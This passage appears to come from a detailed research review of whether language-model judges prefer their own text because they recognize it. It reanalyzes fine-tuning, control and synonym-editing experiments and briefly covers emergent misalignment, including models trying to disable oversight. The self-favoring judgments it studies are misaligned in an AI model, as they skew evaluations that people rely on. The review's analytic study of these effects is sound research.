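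| 500 examples, CNN/DailyMail | 0.764 / 0.787 | 0.65 | 0.959 / 0.970 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2, untrained | 0.514 / 0.511 | 0.73 | 0.505 / 0.505 | 0.50 |
| 2 examples, XSUM | 0.592 / 0.743 | 0.60 | 0.799 / 0.905 | 0.55 |
| 10 examples, XSUM | 0.526 / 0.665 | 0.58 | 0.681 / 0.810 | 0.52 |
| 500 examples, XSUM | 0.454 / 0.485 | 0.58 | 0.793 / 0.788 | 0.51 |
| 2 examples, CNN/DailyMail | 0.357 / 0.502 | 0.67 | 0.567 / 0.703 | 0.54 |
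| 10 examples, CNN/DailyMail | 0.519 / 0.656 | 0.68 | 0.665 / 0.825 | 0.61 |
| 500 examples, CNN/DailyMail | 0.556 / 0.434 | 0.66 | 0.592 / 0.500 | 0.59 |

After fine-tuning on 500 XSUM examples, GPT-3.5's recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.535 to 0.896 and its preference score from 0.582 to 0.898. The change was larger on CNN/DailyMail. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 chose its own summary in both orders in 15% of pairs and the rival's in 33%, and its choice changed with the order in the rest. After fine-tuning on 500 CNN/DailyMail examples, it chose its own in both orders in 95.5% of pairs and the rival's in 1.4%.

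Training on one collection also carried over to the other. GPT-3.5 trained on XSUM scored 0.738 and 0.750 on CNN/DailyMail, and GPT-3.5 trained on CNN/DailyMail scored 0.764 and 0.787 on XSUM. XSUM summaries are a single sentence and CNN/DailyMail summaries are several short lines, so the judge can't only have learned the layout of one collection. It also can't only have learned to avoid human writing. With three rivals in equal numbers, a judge that always told its own summaries from the human's but guessed when the rival was one of the two other models would score (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.67.

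The small runs are harder to interpret. Training on two XSUM examples raised GPT-3.5's recognition on XSUM by almost 0.1, although two pairs of summaries are very little from which to learn a writing style. The same training slightly lowered recognition on CNN/DailyMail, and preference there fell too. Training on vowel counts, one of the control tasks, raised GPT-3.5's XSUM recognition to about the same level as the two examples did, so changes of this size need not reflect anything learned about authorship. The table has one value per configuration and no error bars, so we can't tell how much a second run with different examples would vary.

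In the 500-example runs, the effect on GPT-3.5 is far too big to be noise. It also can't be a bias that the judge had all along, because GPT-3.5's apparent self-preference on its worse summaries in these same collections turned negative when Roytburg and colleagues compared them with proxy answers. Training on authorship questions produced a strong preference in a judge that had at most a weak one before.

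### Llama 2 and the claim of 90% accuracy

Panickssery and colleagues list among their main findings that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both recognize their own text with over 90% accuracy after fine-tuning on 500 examples. But in their table, Llama 2 scores 0.592 when trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail, and 0.454 when trained and tested on XSUM, which is lower than a model with no self-recognition would score.

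The scores are mean confidences, not accuracies, so this is not yet a contradiction. A judge that put 0.55 on the right summary every time would score 0.55 with perfect accuracy. But the paper also counts verdicts, which give an accuracy. The judge sees every pair twice, once in each order. It is right twice if it picks its own summary both times, and once if it picks a different summary the second time. Its accuracy is therefore the share of pairs it got right in both orders, plus half the share where its choice changed.

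By this measure, GPT-3.5 trained and tested on the same collection scores 90% on XSUM and 96% on CNN/DailyMail, while Llama 2 scores 78.5% and 49.8%. Leaving out the reversed pairs raises Llama 2's accuracy on XSUM to 89%. On CNN/DailyMail, it leaves only 7% of the pairs, and Llama 2 got slightly fewer than half of those right. The published results therefore support the claim for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama 2.

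Llama 2's mean scores and verdict counts also can't both be right. When a judge reverses its verdict, it gives its own summary more than half of the probability in one order and less than half in the other, so the average for that pair is at most 0.75. After fine-tuning on two XSUM examples, Llama 2 reversed 99.7% of its preferences on CNN/DailyMail. Its mean preference score there could not have been higher than about 0.751, but the table lists 0.905. A version of Llama 2 trained to always answer "1" should reverse its verdicts and score 0.5. One such version did reverse nearly all its verdicts on CNN/DailyMail, but its listed recognition score is 0.949.

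The verdict counts seem more believable. By these counts, Llama 2's recognition accuracy on XSUM rose steadily from 50% to 53%, 56% and 78.5% after training on 2, 10 and 500 XSUM examples. The share of preference questions it answered in favor of its own summary rose from 51% to 52%, 54% and 74%. Llama 2 then behaves much like a weaker GPT-3.5, at least on XSUM. By the mean scores, however, the same training lowered both its recognition and its preference for its own summaries. Llama 2 can't be used as evidence for the hypothesis without choosing between the two measures, and the paper gives no way to choose.

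### The correlation pair by pair

τ is positive for every fine-tuned judge in the table. Panickssery and colleagues add that it doesn't change meaningfully as recognition improves.

That is roughly true of Llama 2, whose τ falls a little on XSUM and rises a little on CNN/DailyMail, but less true of GPT-3.5. Training GPT-3.5 on two XSUM examples raised its τ on XSUM from 0.41 to 0.69, and training it on 500 raised it to 0.74. So the two answers became more alike well before the judge was good at recognizing its summaries. The researchers also plotted GPT-3.5's two scores for each XSUM pair against each other. After training, the points gathered around the middle and in two corners. In one corner, the judge was sure that a summary was both its own and better, and in the other it was sure that the summary was neither.

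If recognition caused preference within each pair, we would expect a high τ, but a judge that settled on one summary for some other reason and named it in reply to both questions would also produce a high τ. A low τ isn't informative here either. GPT-3.5 trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail has a τ of only 0.42, but it recognized its own summary in both orders in 93% of pairs and preferred it in both orders in 95.5%, so it must have done both in at least 89%. Nearly all its confidences were close to 1, so τ mostly reflects how tiny differences between them are ranked.

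### Training on tasks that have nothing to do with authorship

The researchers trained judges on five control tasks to see what fine-tuning alone does to the two scores. In three, the judge saw the same pairs of summaries and learned to pick the one that was longer, had more vowels, or was more readable by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which gives better scores to text with short words and sentences. In the other two, the judge learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random.

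These are GPT-3.5's scores after the first three:

| Control task and training collection | XSUM: recognition / preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition / preference |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.535 / 0.582 | 0.481 / 0.431 |
| Length, XSUM | 0.572 / 0.567 | 0.474 / 0.427 |
| Length, CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 / 0.572 | 0.169 / 0.188 |
| Vowel count, XSUM | 0.600 / 0.598 | 0.416 / 0.326 |
| Vowel count, CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 / 0.586 | 0.176 / 0.171 |
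| Readability, XSUM | 0.405 / 0.399 | 0.505 / 0.531 |
| Readability, CNN/DailyMail | 0.450 / 0.416 | 0.617 / 0.629 |

Panickssery and colleagues plotted self-preference against self-recognition for all the judges, and found that the control judges fall on the same line as those trained on recognition. They take this as support for the hypothesis. On their reading, fine-tuning raises or lowers self-preference by raising or lowering recognition, depending on the kind of training, rather than producing self-preference by itself.

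The two simplest controls add little to this evidence. A judge that always answers "1", or answers at random, scores 0.5 on both questions regardless of the summaries. GPT-3.5 scored 0.5 on both questions in all of these runs, except for one score of 0.501. These points would lie on the line even if recognition had no influence on preference.

In the most interesting control, GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer of two CNN/DailyMail summaries. Its recognition score on that collection then fell from 0.481 to 0.169, and its preference score from 0.431 to 0.188. These drops don't show that the judge lost the ability to recognize its own text and with it the preference, because a judge without that ability would score 0.5 on recognition. At 0.169, the judge separates its own summaries from the others quite well but names the wrong one, so reversing all of its answers would give a score of 0.831.

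The length-trained judge probably kept picking the longer summary, whether asked which one it had written or which one it preferred, and GPT-3.5's CNN/DailyMail summaries are probably shorter than most of the rival ones. Training on vowel counts gives almost the same scores, which fits this explanation because a longer text usually has more vowels. On XSUM, where every model had to write a single sentence, the length-trained judge scores 0.574 and 0.572 on the two questions, as it would if GPT-3.5's sentences were slightly longer than average.

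In an earlier version of the paper, from April 2024, Panickssery and colleagues anticipate part of this by pointing out that a judge may recognize itself by a property such as verbosity. If training on verbosity then raised both recognition and preference, verbosity would be part of how recognition works, not a confounder. This is a fair point in general, but it doesn't cover the length run on CNN/DailyMail, where relying on length led the judge to pick the wrong author in most pairs. It's hard to call that recognition, and if it isn't, the drop in preference can't be an effect of recognizing less.

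Readability had smaller effects, lowering the scores on XSUM and raising them on CNN/DailyMail. The two scores again stayed close together. The controls do show that fine-tuning doesn't automatically make a judge favor itself, which they were partly meant to test.

### The test against reverse causation

The researchers also considered that the causation might be reversed. Perhaps training had made the model a better writer. The judge would then recognize its own summaries by their quality and prefer them for that same quality, which would not be favoritism.

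To check this, Panickssery and colleagues had the fine-tuned models write new summaries and asked language-model judges to compare them with the original models' summaries. Some of the fine-tuned models could no longer summarize. Some of their summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2", perhaps because those were the only replies they had been trained to give. For the remaining models, the average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 that would mean no preference. It was above 0.51 in only 22% of the combinations of judge and collection.

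This is good evidence that training did not improve the models' writing. Better writing would only be a concern if the researchers tested the fine-tuned judges on new summaries, since the original summaries were the same before and after training.

The test doesn't rule out a different kind of reverse causation, in which perceived quality influences the answer about authorship. St. Amand and colleagues found that untrained judges often identify whichever text they rate higher as their own. Suppose GPT-3.5 does this too, and is then trained on 500 examples in which the right answer is always its own summary. It could improve by still answering according to perceived quality, but giving features of its own style more weight when it judges quality. Recognition would then improve *because* preference had changed. This could happen without the summaries getting any better, so an average of 0.46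 isn't evidence against it.

### One answer to two questions

A simpler explanation for the results than any of these is that fine-tuning may have taught the judge to pick its own summary in response to any question in the same format. The recognition and preference prompts are nearly the same. Both begin with the same general instructions, present the article and the two summaries in the same layout, and require "1" or "2" as the only reply. During fine-tuning, every prompt with this layout contained the same question, so the judge could answer perfectly while ignoring it. If so, its preference score would rise together with its recognition score, but the judge wouldn't have come to like its own text in any further sense.

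GPT-3.5's scores fit well with the idea that the judge gives the same answer to the recognition and preference questions, though this is an inference from the published scores that the paper doesn't report. On XSUM, the recognition and preference scores of each of the 16 fine-tuned versions differ by less than 0.035, while those of the untrained model differ by 0.047. A line fitted to the 17 points has a slope of about 1.01, and on CNN/DailyMail about 1.02. Giving the same answer to both questions would produce a slope of 1. If recognition were one of several influences on preference, one might expect a flatter line, since the judge would still give some weight to the quality of the summaries.

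The length-trained judge fits too, and I think it is the best single piece of evidence for this reading.

The model trained on length seems to have kept answering the length question when the researchers asked it two others. If so, training on authorship can presumably have the same effect.

GPT-3.5's results on CNN/DailyMail don't entirely fit this pattern. After training on 2 or 10 examples, its two scores were 0.07 to 0.10 apart, more than before training, so the wording of the question still made a difference. The scores came within about 0.01 of each other only in the runs with 500 examples.

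Llama 2's mean scores scatter much more. They differ by up to 0.27 between the two questions, and the correlation between them across its 17 versions is about 0.6 on XSUM and 0.8 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.99 and 0.97 for GPT-3.5. If these scores are correct, Llama 2 did not simply repeat its answers, and the linear trend in the plot comes mostly from GPT-3.5. But the scores are incompatible with the verdict counts. On XSUM, the share of questions that Llama 2 answered in favor of its own summary never differs by more than about 4 percentage points between recognition and preference. Whether the Llama 2 results support the one-answer reading or count against it therefore depends on which set of numbers is correct.

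#### Changing the format of the reply

A better check is to change the form of the reply. In the individual format, a judge sees only one summary at a time, so a habit of naming the digit that belongs to its own summary doesn't help. The researchers also used this format to test the judges they had trained on pairs, and the results for GPT-3.5 after 500 examples are mixed. Each cell again gives recognition, then preference.

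| Test collection and training | Against GPT-4 | Against human writers |
|---|---|---|
| XSUM, untrained | 0.500 / 0.496 | 0.581 / 0.528 |
| XSUM, trained on XSUM | 0.519 / 0.527 | 0.778 / 0.753 |
| XSUM, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.539 / 0.498 | 0.892 / 0.658 |
| CNN/DailyMail, untrained | 0.493 / 0.492 | 0.518 / 0.516 |
| CNN/DailyMail, trained on XSUM | 0.495 / 0.536 | 0.671 / 0.602 |
| CNN/DailyMail, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.721 / 0.494 | 0.888 / 0.625 |

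(The paper's captions label both sets of CNN/DailyMail scores as recognition. The second set is almost certainly preference, since it stands where the preference scores stand for XSUM.)

Self-preference rose in every comparison with human writers, and on XSUM it went from 0.528 to 0.753. A repeated digit can't explain this increase. Training on pairs changed how GPT-3.5 rates single summaries, so the one-answer reading can't fully explain the results.

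But recognition also improved in some cases with little or no change in preference. GPT-3.5 trained on CNN/DailyMail became much better at telling its own summaries in that collection from GPT-4's, with recognition rising from 0.493 to 0.721, while its preference stayed at 0.49. Against summaries by Anthropic's Claude 2, which was not among the rivals in training, recognition rose from 0.498 to 0.806 and preference only from 0.499 to 0.538. Ratings do have a narrower range than yes-or-no answers, because even a 5 against a 4 gives only 0.56. That could hide a small preference, but a score of 0.494 against GPT-4 leaves little room for one. The GPT-4 result therefore counts against the claim that recognition is enough to produce preference.

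Part of the apparent improvement in recognizing single texts can come from training unrelated to authorship. After control training to count vowels in CNN/DailyMail summaries, GPT-3.5's single-text recognition score against human writers on XSUM rose from 0.581 to 0.742, and its self-preference score rose from 0.528 to 0.578. Llama 2's single-text scores barely changed after any training.

#### Newer models

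St. Amand and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B. For each model, they prepared 100 examples per kind of text, held out a fifth for validation, and trained on the rest for 20 epochs. Training on authorship questions about open-ended chat raised the rate at which the models preferred their own text, although none of the training examples asked about preference. The median rise was 0.25 for pairs and 0.07 for single texts. Part of this difference comes from the correction for judges that always give the same answer, which halves the single-text scores, but doubling 0.07 gives only 0.14.

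The researchers then used the trained models as judges on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions, where the judge ranks the answers of all the models, including its own, instead of choosing between "1" and "2". After training on pairs of chat answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher and Qwen 0.45 places higher. Training on single chat answers gave smaller gains of 0.14 and 0.37. The shifts were weaker and less consistent when the training text appeared as the model's own earlier replies or came from other kinds of task. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training, even though it chose its own text more often when asked for a simple preference.

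In two of the three models, training on authorship affects judgments that need a different kind of reply. The effect shrinks as the test format moves away from the training format, and it reverses in Llama 3.1 8B. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that the reversal may be noise, or that the smallest model couldn't apply a yes-or-no skill to ranking. The same pattern would appear if the models were partly repeating the answers they learned in training. It seems likely that recognition influences preference and the models also repeat trained answers, and that the near-perfect line in GPT-3.5's pairwise scores therefore overstates the influence of recognition.

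#### How to tell the two apart

Two simple experiments could help show whether a judge trained on recognition favors its own text or only repeats its trained answer. The first would ask which summary is *worse*, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. A judge that favors its own text should name the rival's summary, while one that repeats its trained answer will name its own. The second would ask which summary is longer. If the judge still picks its own when its own is plainly shorter, its answers to the preference question are weak evidence about preference.

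The training examples could also mix authorship questions with questions about length, readability and factual errors, all in the same layout, so that the judge would have to read the question to answer correctly. A rise in self-preference after such training would be much more convincing evidence that self-recognition causes it. Panickssery and colleagues plan to mix recognition examples with ordinary instruction data, though their aim is to cover a wider range of recognition ability. Experiments that change the author's name on a summary avoid the problem because they need no training.

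Panickssery and colleagues claim less than the plot might suggest. They wrote in April 2024 that their experiments "can only provide evidence towards the causal hypothesis without fully validating it", and that ruling out more confounders would strengthen the argument only up to a point. In the version published at NeurIPS, they call the results initial evidence and add that the control experiments can't support the example-level claim.

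## Teaching a judge to claim another model's text

A judge that learns to recognize its own text often comes to prefer that text more. This fits the claim that recognition causes preference, but training may also have made the judge better at detecting style. A judge that already slightly preferred its own style would then identify it more reliably and choose it more often, regardless of who it thought wrote the text.

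St. Amand and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by training a judge to claim falsely that it had written another model's answers. They call this adversarial training, but "redirected training" describes it better. If judges prefer text they identify as their own, this judge should start to favor the other model's answers. If the training only makes the judge better at distinguishing styles, there is no new reason to expect it to favor them.

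However, a judge may learn to select the other model's text whenever it has to choose, without forming any belief about who wrote it. That would also raise its preference for the other model. A shift in preference is therefore evidence against the sharper-eye explanation, but it doesn't establish that believed authorship is the cause.

### The training runs

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone. To each large table of parameters W that it adapts, LoRA adds a correction made from two much thinner tables:

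W′ = W + UV.

Training changes only U and V. The rank, here 32, is the number of columns in U and the number of rows in V. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while U and V together hold about 262,000, about 1.6% as many.

Each training set was half the judge's own text and half another model's. The 80 examples left after setting some aside for validation made five batches of 16, so 20 passes took 100 updates, which is very little training by current standards.

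The researchers did seven ordinary runs per model, in which a judge learned to claim its own text. Four used open-ended chat, one for each combination of format (pairs or single texts) and placement (inside the user's message or as earlier replies by the model). The other three used pairs of summaries, programs or answers to sensitive questions, always inside the user's message.

The study included only four redirected runs, none of them with Llama. All four used chat answers placed inside the user's message. GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim the answers of Qwen 3.0 30B, once from pairs and once from single texts. Qwen learned to claim the answers of GPT-OSS 120B in the same two formats. The researchers chose the larger GPT-OSS model because Qwen could too easily tell the smaller one's text from its own.

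### From claiming a text to preferring it

After ordinary training, self-preference rose by a median of 0.25 in pairs and 0.07 for single texts, but the gains differed widely between models. The redirected runs vary just as much. In the table, the preference columns show the change in how strongly the judge prefers the text it learned to claim, averaged over its training runs. The last column shows the change in that text's average rank after training on pairs of chat answers, where positive numbers mean it moved up.

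| Judge, and whose text it learned to claim | Preference, pairs | Preference, single texts | Places gained in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, its own | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3.0 30B's | +0.52 | +0.36 | +1.14 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B, its own | +0.47 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B, GPT-OSS 120B's | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own | +0.31 | +0.17 | down in five of seven runs |

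Redirected training clearly succeeded only with GPT-OSS 20B, which came to prefer Qwen's answers much more in both formats. That increase is hard to explain by better style recognition alone. Qwen's preference for GPT-OSS 120B's answers barely rose when it was asked directly about quality, and didn't rise at all when it judged single texts.

The false claims of authorship also carried over to formats and kinds of text that the judges had not trained on. After training on pairs, GPT-OSS 20B improved by 0.23 at claiming Qwen's single texts, and after training on single texts it improved by the same amount on pairs. The gain on single texts can't come from a habit of naming a particular digit, because the researchers ask about each text twice and swap the meanings of "1" and "2". GPT-OSS 20B also claimed Qwen's summaries, programs and answers to sensitive questions more often, with gains between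 0.28 and 0.43.

Qwen's results on other kinds of text are more extreme. Its rate of claiming GPT-OSS 120B's text rose by 0.75 on summaries and by 0.95 on sensitive questions, but fell by 0.05 on programs. Since a rate can't go above 1, Qwen must have claimed GPT-OSS 120B's answers to sensitive questions at most 5% of the time before training and at least 95% of the time afterward.

Qwen may not have learned what GPT-OSS 120B's writing looks like. St. Amand and colleagues mention that GPT-OSS 120B refuses most of the sensitive questions, so many of the pairs for these questions probably consisted of a full answer by Qwen and a refusal by GPT-OSS. Qwen went from claiming the answers to claiming the refusals, even though it had trained only on ordinary chat, where refusals should be rare. A simpler lesson would explain the switch. If the training pairs set Qwen's own answer against GPT-OSS's,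 as they seem to have done, Qwen could get every label right by picking whichever text it would normally *not* claim, and would then have learned to disown its own text rather than to adopt another model's.

The false claims also hardly carried over to answers that appeared as the judge's own earlier replies. In pairs, the change was −0.01 for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.09 for Qwen, and for single texts it was 0.06 and 0.07. If training had changed a judge's general belief about which text is its own, we would expect a change here too. The learned behavior seems to depend partly on the answers being inside a user's message, which is also where a judge normally reads them.

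### Why a ranking is a harder test

In the pairwise tests, the preference question has the same layout as the training question and allows the same two replies. A judge that only repeats its trained answer will therefore appear to have changed its preference. The 2024 fine-tuning runs by Panickssery and colleagues have the same weakness.

The AlpacaEval 2.0 rankings are further removed from the training. The answers come from the original models, so training affects only the judging. St. Amand and colleagues average the judge's rank for one model's answers over the 805 instructions, and compare the averages from before and after training.

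A judge can't rank answers by repeating a single digit. It has to place every answer, including many by models that played no part in its training. The prompt is about the quality of the answers, not about which of them the judge wrote. A learned habit can still affect the ranking, because a judge with a general tendency to select Qwen's text may also rank that text first. But the habit would have to be broader than one that could explain the judge's pairwise choices.

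The test differs from the training data more in format than in content. AlpacaEval's instructions resemble the open-ended chat used in training, which may be why training on chat shifted the rankings more than training on other text did.

### How large the shifts are

After learning to claim Qwen's answers as its own, GPT-OSS 20B moved them up by 1.14 places on average. This is the largest reported shift and exceeds the 0.76 places that GPT-OSS 20B's own answers gained in the matching ordinary run. Qwen moved GPT-OSS 120B's answers up by 0.33 places.

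The sizes of the shifts help show whether the judges had only learned to disown their own text. If a judge only moved its own answer down the list, any other answer could rise by at most one place, by moving past it. The average of 0.33 places is well within that limit, so disowning could explain all of Qwen's shift, but it can't explain a shift of 1.14 places. For that, Qwen's answers must have overtaken those of some third model on at least some of the instructions.

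However, that third model could be GPT-OSS 120B, which comes from the same developer and family as the judge and probably writes in a similar style. A judge that had learned to reject GPT-OSS-like text would rank both GPT-OSS models' answers lower, which could raise Qwen's by up to two places. If GPT-OSS 20B had instead come to favor Qwen's text, Qwen's answers should rise past every other model's. The ranks of all the models before and after training would distinguish these explanations, but for the redirected runs, the paper reports only the rank of the model whose text the judge learned to claim.

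It's also hard to say how much of each shift is due to chance, because the paper has no repeated training runs or error bars for the rank changes. Training the same model again with other examples, or with the same examples in another order, could give a different judge. Averaging over 805 instructions does remove most of the noise from individual instructions. If the change in rank on a single instruction had a standard deviation of 3 places, the standard error of the average would be 3/√805, or about 0.11, and even a shift of 0.33 would be about three standard errors from zero.

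The results for Llama 3.1 8B give some idea of how large that variation might be. If these mostly negative results are noise, as the researchers suggest they may be, a single result of +0.33, or the +0.14 that GPT-OSS 20B showed after ordinary training on single texts, is weak evidence. The 1.14 and 0.76 are more convincing because they are larger and both come from a judge whose results moved in the direction of its training labels each time.

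The shifts don't match the changes in recognition very well either. After ordinary training in one format, GPT-OSS 20B's recognition in the other formats changed by between −0.05 and 0.07, while Qwen's rose by between 0.13 and 0.56. Yet after training on pairs of chat answers, GPT-OSS moved its own answers up more than Qwen did, the opposite of what one would expect if better recognition led to stronger self-preference. These recognition figures leave out the format that each judge had trained on, where GPT-OSS may have improved more.

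### Could quality still explain it?

On the pairwise preference question, both judges moved a lot toward Qwen's text and very little toward GPT-OSS text, regardless of which was their own. GPT-OSS 20B's preference rose by 0.52 for Qwen's answers and 0.05 for its own, while Qwen's rose by 0.47 for its own answers and 0.08 for GPT-OSS 120B's. This might happen if Qwen's answers were better. Untrained judges tend to claim the text they prefer, so perhaps the training only took effect where its labels matched the judge's existing preference.

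GPT-OSS 20B's rate of preferring Qwen's answers rose by an average of 0.52, so the judge chose them in at most 48% of pairs before training and at least 52% after. Training therefore changed which answers the judge usually preferred, and didn't just strengthen a view of quality it already held.

A better explanation for the asymmetry is that both judges may have already favored GPT-OSS answers before training, so neither could move much further in that direction. Qwen's results offer some support for this. Its recognition of its own chat answers in pairs rose by 0.56 after training in other formats, so it must have started at 0.44 or below, which means that Qwen originally claimed its rival's answer more often than its own.

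Answer quality also can't explain why GPT-OSS 20B favored its own answers more after one kind of training and Qwen's more after the other, because the AlpacaEval answers were the same in both cases. The main strength of redirected training is that it shows the difference came from the labels.

But training may have changed what the judge considers good, as it may have in the 2024 runs. GPT-OSS 20B was trained on labels that marked Qwen's answers as its own. It could fit those labels by learning to prefer whatever distinguishes Qwen's answers, such as their formatting or length, and claiming the answers because it prefers them.

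A higher rank also isn't necessarily a mistake. St. Amand and colleagues note that they didn't check whether the new rankings were more or less accurate. If GPT-OSS 20B had placed Qwen's answers too low before fine-tuning, part of the 1.14-place rise would be a correction.

A further control would test the role of "self" more directly. The researchers could train GPT-OSS 20B on the same pairs with the same correct digits, but ask which response *Qwen* wrote, so that the judge learns to pick out the same text without claiming it. If Qwen's answers still rose by about 1.14 places, the judge's belief that it wrote them would not explain the shift. If they stayed where they were, the case for believed authorship as the cause would be much stronger. The redirected runs so far show fairly well that, for one judge, training it to claim a text makes it favor that text even in a quite different task.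 They don't show whether the effect comes from claiming the text or from practice in choosing it.

### Side effects of recognition training

Training on authorship can also change behavior unrelated to judging. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice. They trained three models to pick their own summaries from 2,000 pairs of news summaries, each with one by the model itself and one by Anthropic's Claude. The setup closely follows the 2024 experiments.

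Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art raised its average score on four misalignment measures from 0.03 to 0.49. Recognition training afterward brought the average almost back to its original level. Training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions worked about equally well, so recognition isn't needed to reverse the misalignment. When the extra training came before the harmful examples, recognition training was the only one of the four kinds that improved all of GPT-4.1's measures. Its advantage was mild, and in the other two models it depended on which harmful dataset was used.

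Tagade and colleagues also trained models on randomly assigned authorship labels. In Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B (a model by ByteDance), this training worsened the misalignment from harmful fine-tuning, whether it came before or after that fine-tuning. They couldn't measure the effect in GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's safety checks rejected the resulting models. Training with true labels and training with random labels used the same prompts and summaries, so the difference must come from what the models learned from the labels.

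These experiments didn't measure self-preference, but they suggest that recognition training changes more than a single ability. If labels on news summaries can affect whether a model answers truthfully or tries to disable its oversight, they may also affect how it judges quality. The consistently false labels used in redirected training could have side effects of their own. Researchers could look for these by removing the judge's own answers and the claimed model's answers from the AlpacaEval rankings and checking whether the remaining models keep their order. If the order changes, training has altered more than whose text the judge favors.

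## Changing a few words in the judge's own answer

Fine-tuning may change more about a judge than its ability to recognize its own text. Editing an answer leaves the judge unchanged, so it can test the example-level claim that a judge favors a particular answer because it recognizes that answer as its own. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words in a judge's answer with synonyms. Judges then chose their own wrong answers less often. They also recognized their answers less often, but that drop is probably too small to explain the change in preference.

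### The procedure

The questions come from QuALITY, the reading test on which Roytburg and colleagues ran many of their proxy comparisons. The part that Mahbub and Feng used has 2,086 questions with four options each, about passages of around 4,200 words. Five models acted as both writers and judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The experiment then has four steps:

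1. Each model reads the passage, picks an option and gives a short reason for it. The researchers pair the answers of different models and keep only the pairs in which exactly one answer is correct.
2. The judge gets the passage, the question, its own answer and a rival's, and has to reply with "1" or "2". It sees the pair in both orders, and the researchers drop the verdict if the two replies disagree.
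3. An outside model, Llama-3.3-70B, picks two words in the judge's reason and suggests synonyms. It has to avoid words that also occur in the question, and very common words such as "the".
4. The judge compares the edited answer with the rival's unchanged one.

In the harmful cases, where only the rival's answer is right, accuracy is the percentage of verdicts for the rival, and harmful self-preference is 100% minus accuracy.

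Feng (2025) gives an example of such a pair in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*. The question is how a ship in a science fiction story found its way through an alien cosmos. One model answers that the crew calculated the route, and points to one character's astrogation and the crew's "efforts to plot a course". The other answers that they sighted alien stars. An edit like Mahbub and Feng's might change two of the 27 words in the first model's reason, turning "efforts" into "attempts" and "evidenced" into "shown", without changing the model's answer.

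The prompt instructs the judge to choose the *correct* answer, so the judge can choose its own simply because it still rates the same option as correct. Replacing words with synonyms doesn't remove that reason for choosing it.

Mahbub and Feng used an outside model for the edits to avoid favoring any of the judges. But that model is a Llama model, as are three of the five judges, so its word choices may be closer to theirs than to Qwen's or DeepSeek's.

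### Why two words might hide an author

The idea comes from research on detecting machine-written text. Since a model's own text consists mostly of words that it considers likely, a small change will usually put a less likely word in place of a likely one. Human writers don't choose words by the model's probabilities, and a change to their text can move its probability in either direction. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, turned this into a score for a text x:

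d(x) = ln p(x) − average of ln p(x̃),

where p is the probability that the suspected model gives to the whole text and each x̃ is a slightly rewritten version. To make the rewrites, a second model fills in gaps of two words each, which together cover 15% of the text. A large d(x) suggests that the suspected model wrote the text.

Suppose a judge has written a 40-token reason and gives it a total log probability of −20. The perplexity is exp(20/40), or 1.65. An editor then replaces two tokens that each had a probability of 0.5 with synonyms that the judge gives a probability of 0.01. Each replacement lowers the total by ln(0.5/0.01), about 3.9, so the total falls to about −27.8 and the perplexity rises to 2.0. If another model wrote the reason, the judge may have given the original words a probability of only 0.05. The same synonyms would then lower the total by only 1.6 each, and the perplexity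 would rise much less.

Mahbub and Feng reasoned that self-recognition might depend on similar cues, so a few synonyms would be enough to disrupt it. The detection results don't quite imply this. *DetectGPT* still worked fairly well after another model had rewritten nearly a quarter of the text. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one, stayed above 0.8. If a judge could use all the information in its own probabilities, it should still recognize its own answer after 7% of the words were changed.

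A judge may not need many rewrites of an answer to recognize it as its own. *DetectGPT* is most reliable with about a hundred rewrites, which a judge doesn't have, but *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids the repeated scoring by using the model's probabilities for each token. Most of the necessary information is therefore available when a model reads a text once.

Other work also suggests that traces of authorship inside a model are hard to erase. G. and Lindsey told all their models to write as pirates, or as scientists, and each model still had lower entropy on its own text than on text the others wrote in the same persona. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, one of Mahbub and Feng's judges. The classifier separated the model's one- or two-sentence news summaries from human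 ones with an AUROC above 0.99, whether or not the model was also given the prompt that had produced the summary. Perplexity did about as well with the prompt but no better than chance without it. Since the comparison was only with human text, the classifier may partly have learned to detect machine writing in general.

So a two-word edit probably leaves plenty of evidence of authorship. It can still change the judge's reply if that reply depends on a small, easily altered part of the evidence, such as a few characteristic words.

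### Recognition and preference on the harmful cases

Before any edits, the stronger judges overrated their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of comparisons, although that answer deserved to win in only 66%. The weaker judges underrated their own answers, often preferring another model's reasoning when their own answer was right.

In separate prompts, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Over 6,669 comparisons on the harmful cases, recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63, which is high for single yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers conclude that models are much more likely to favor wrong answers that they recognize as their own.

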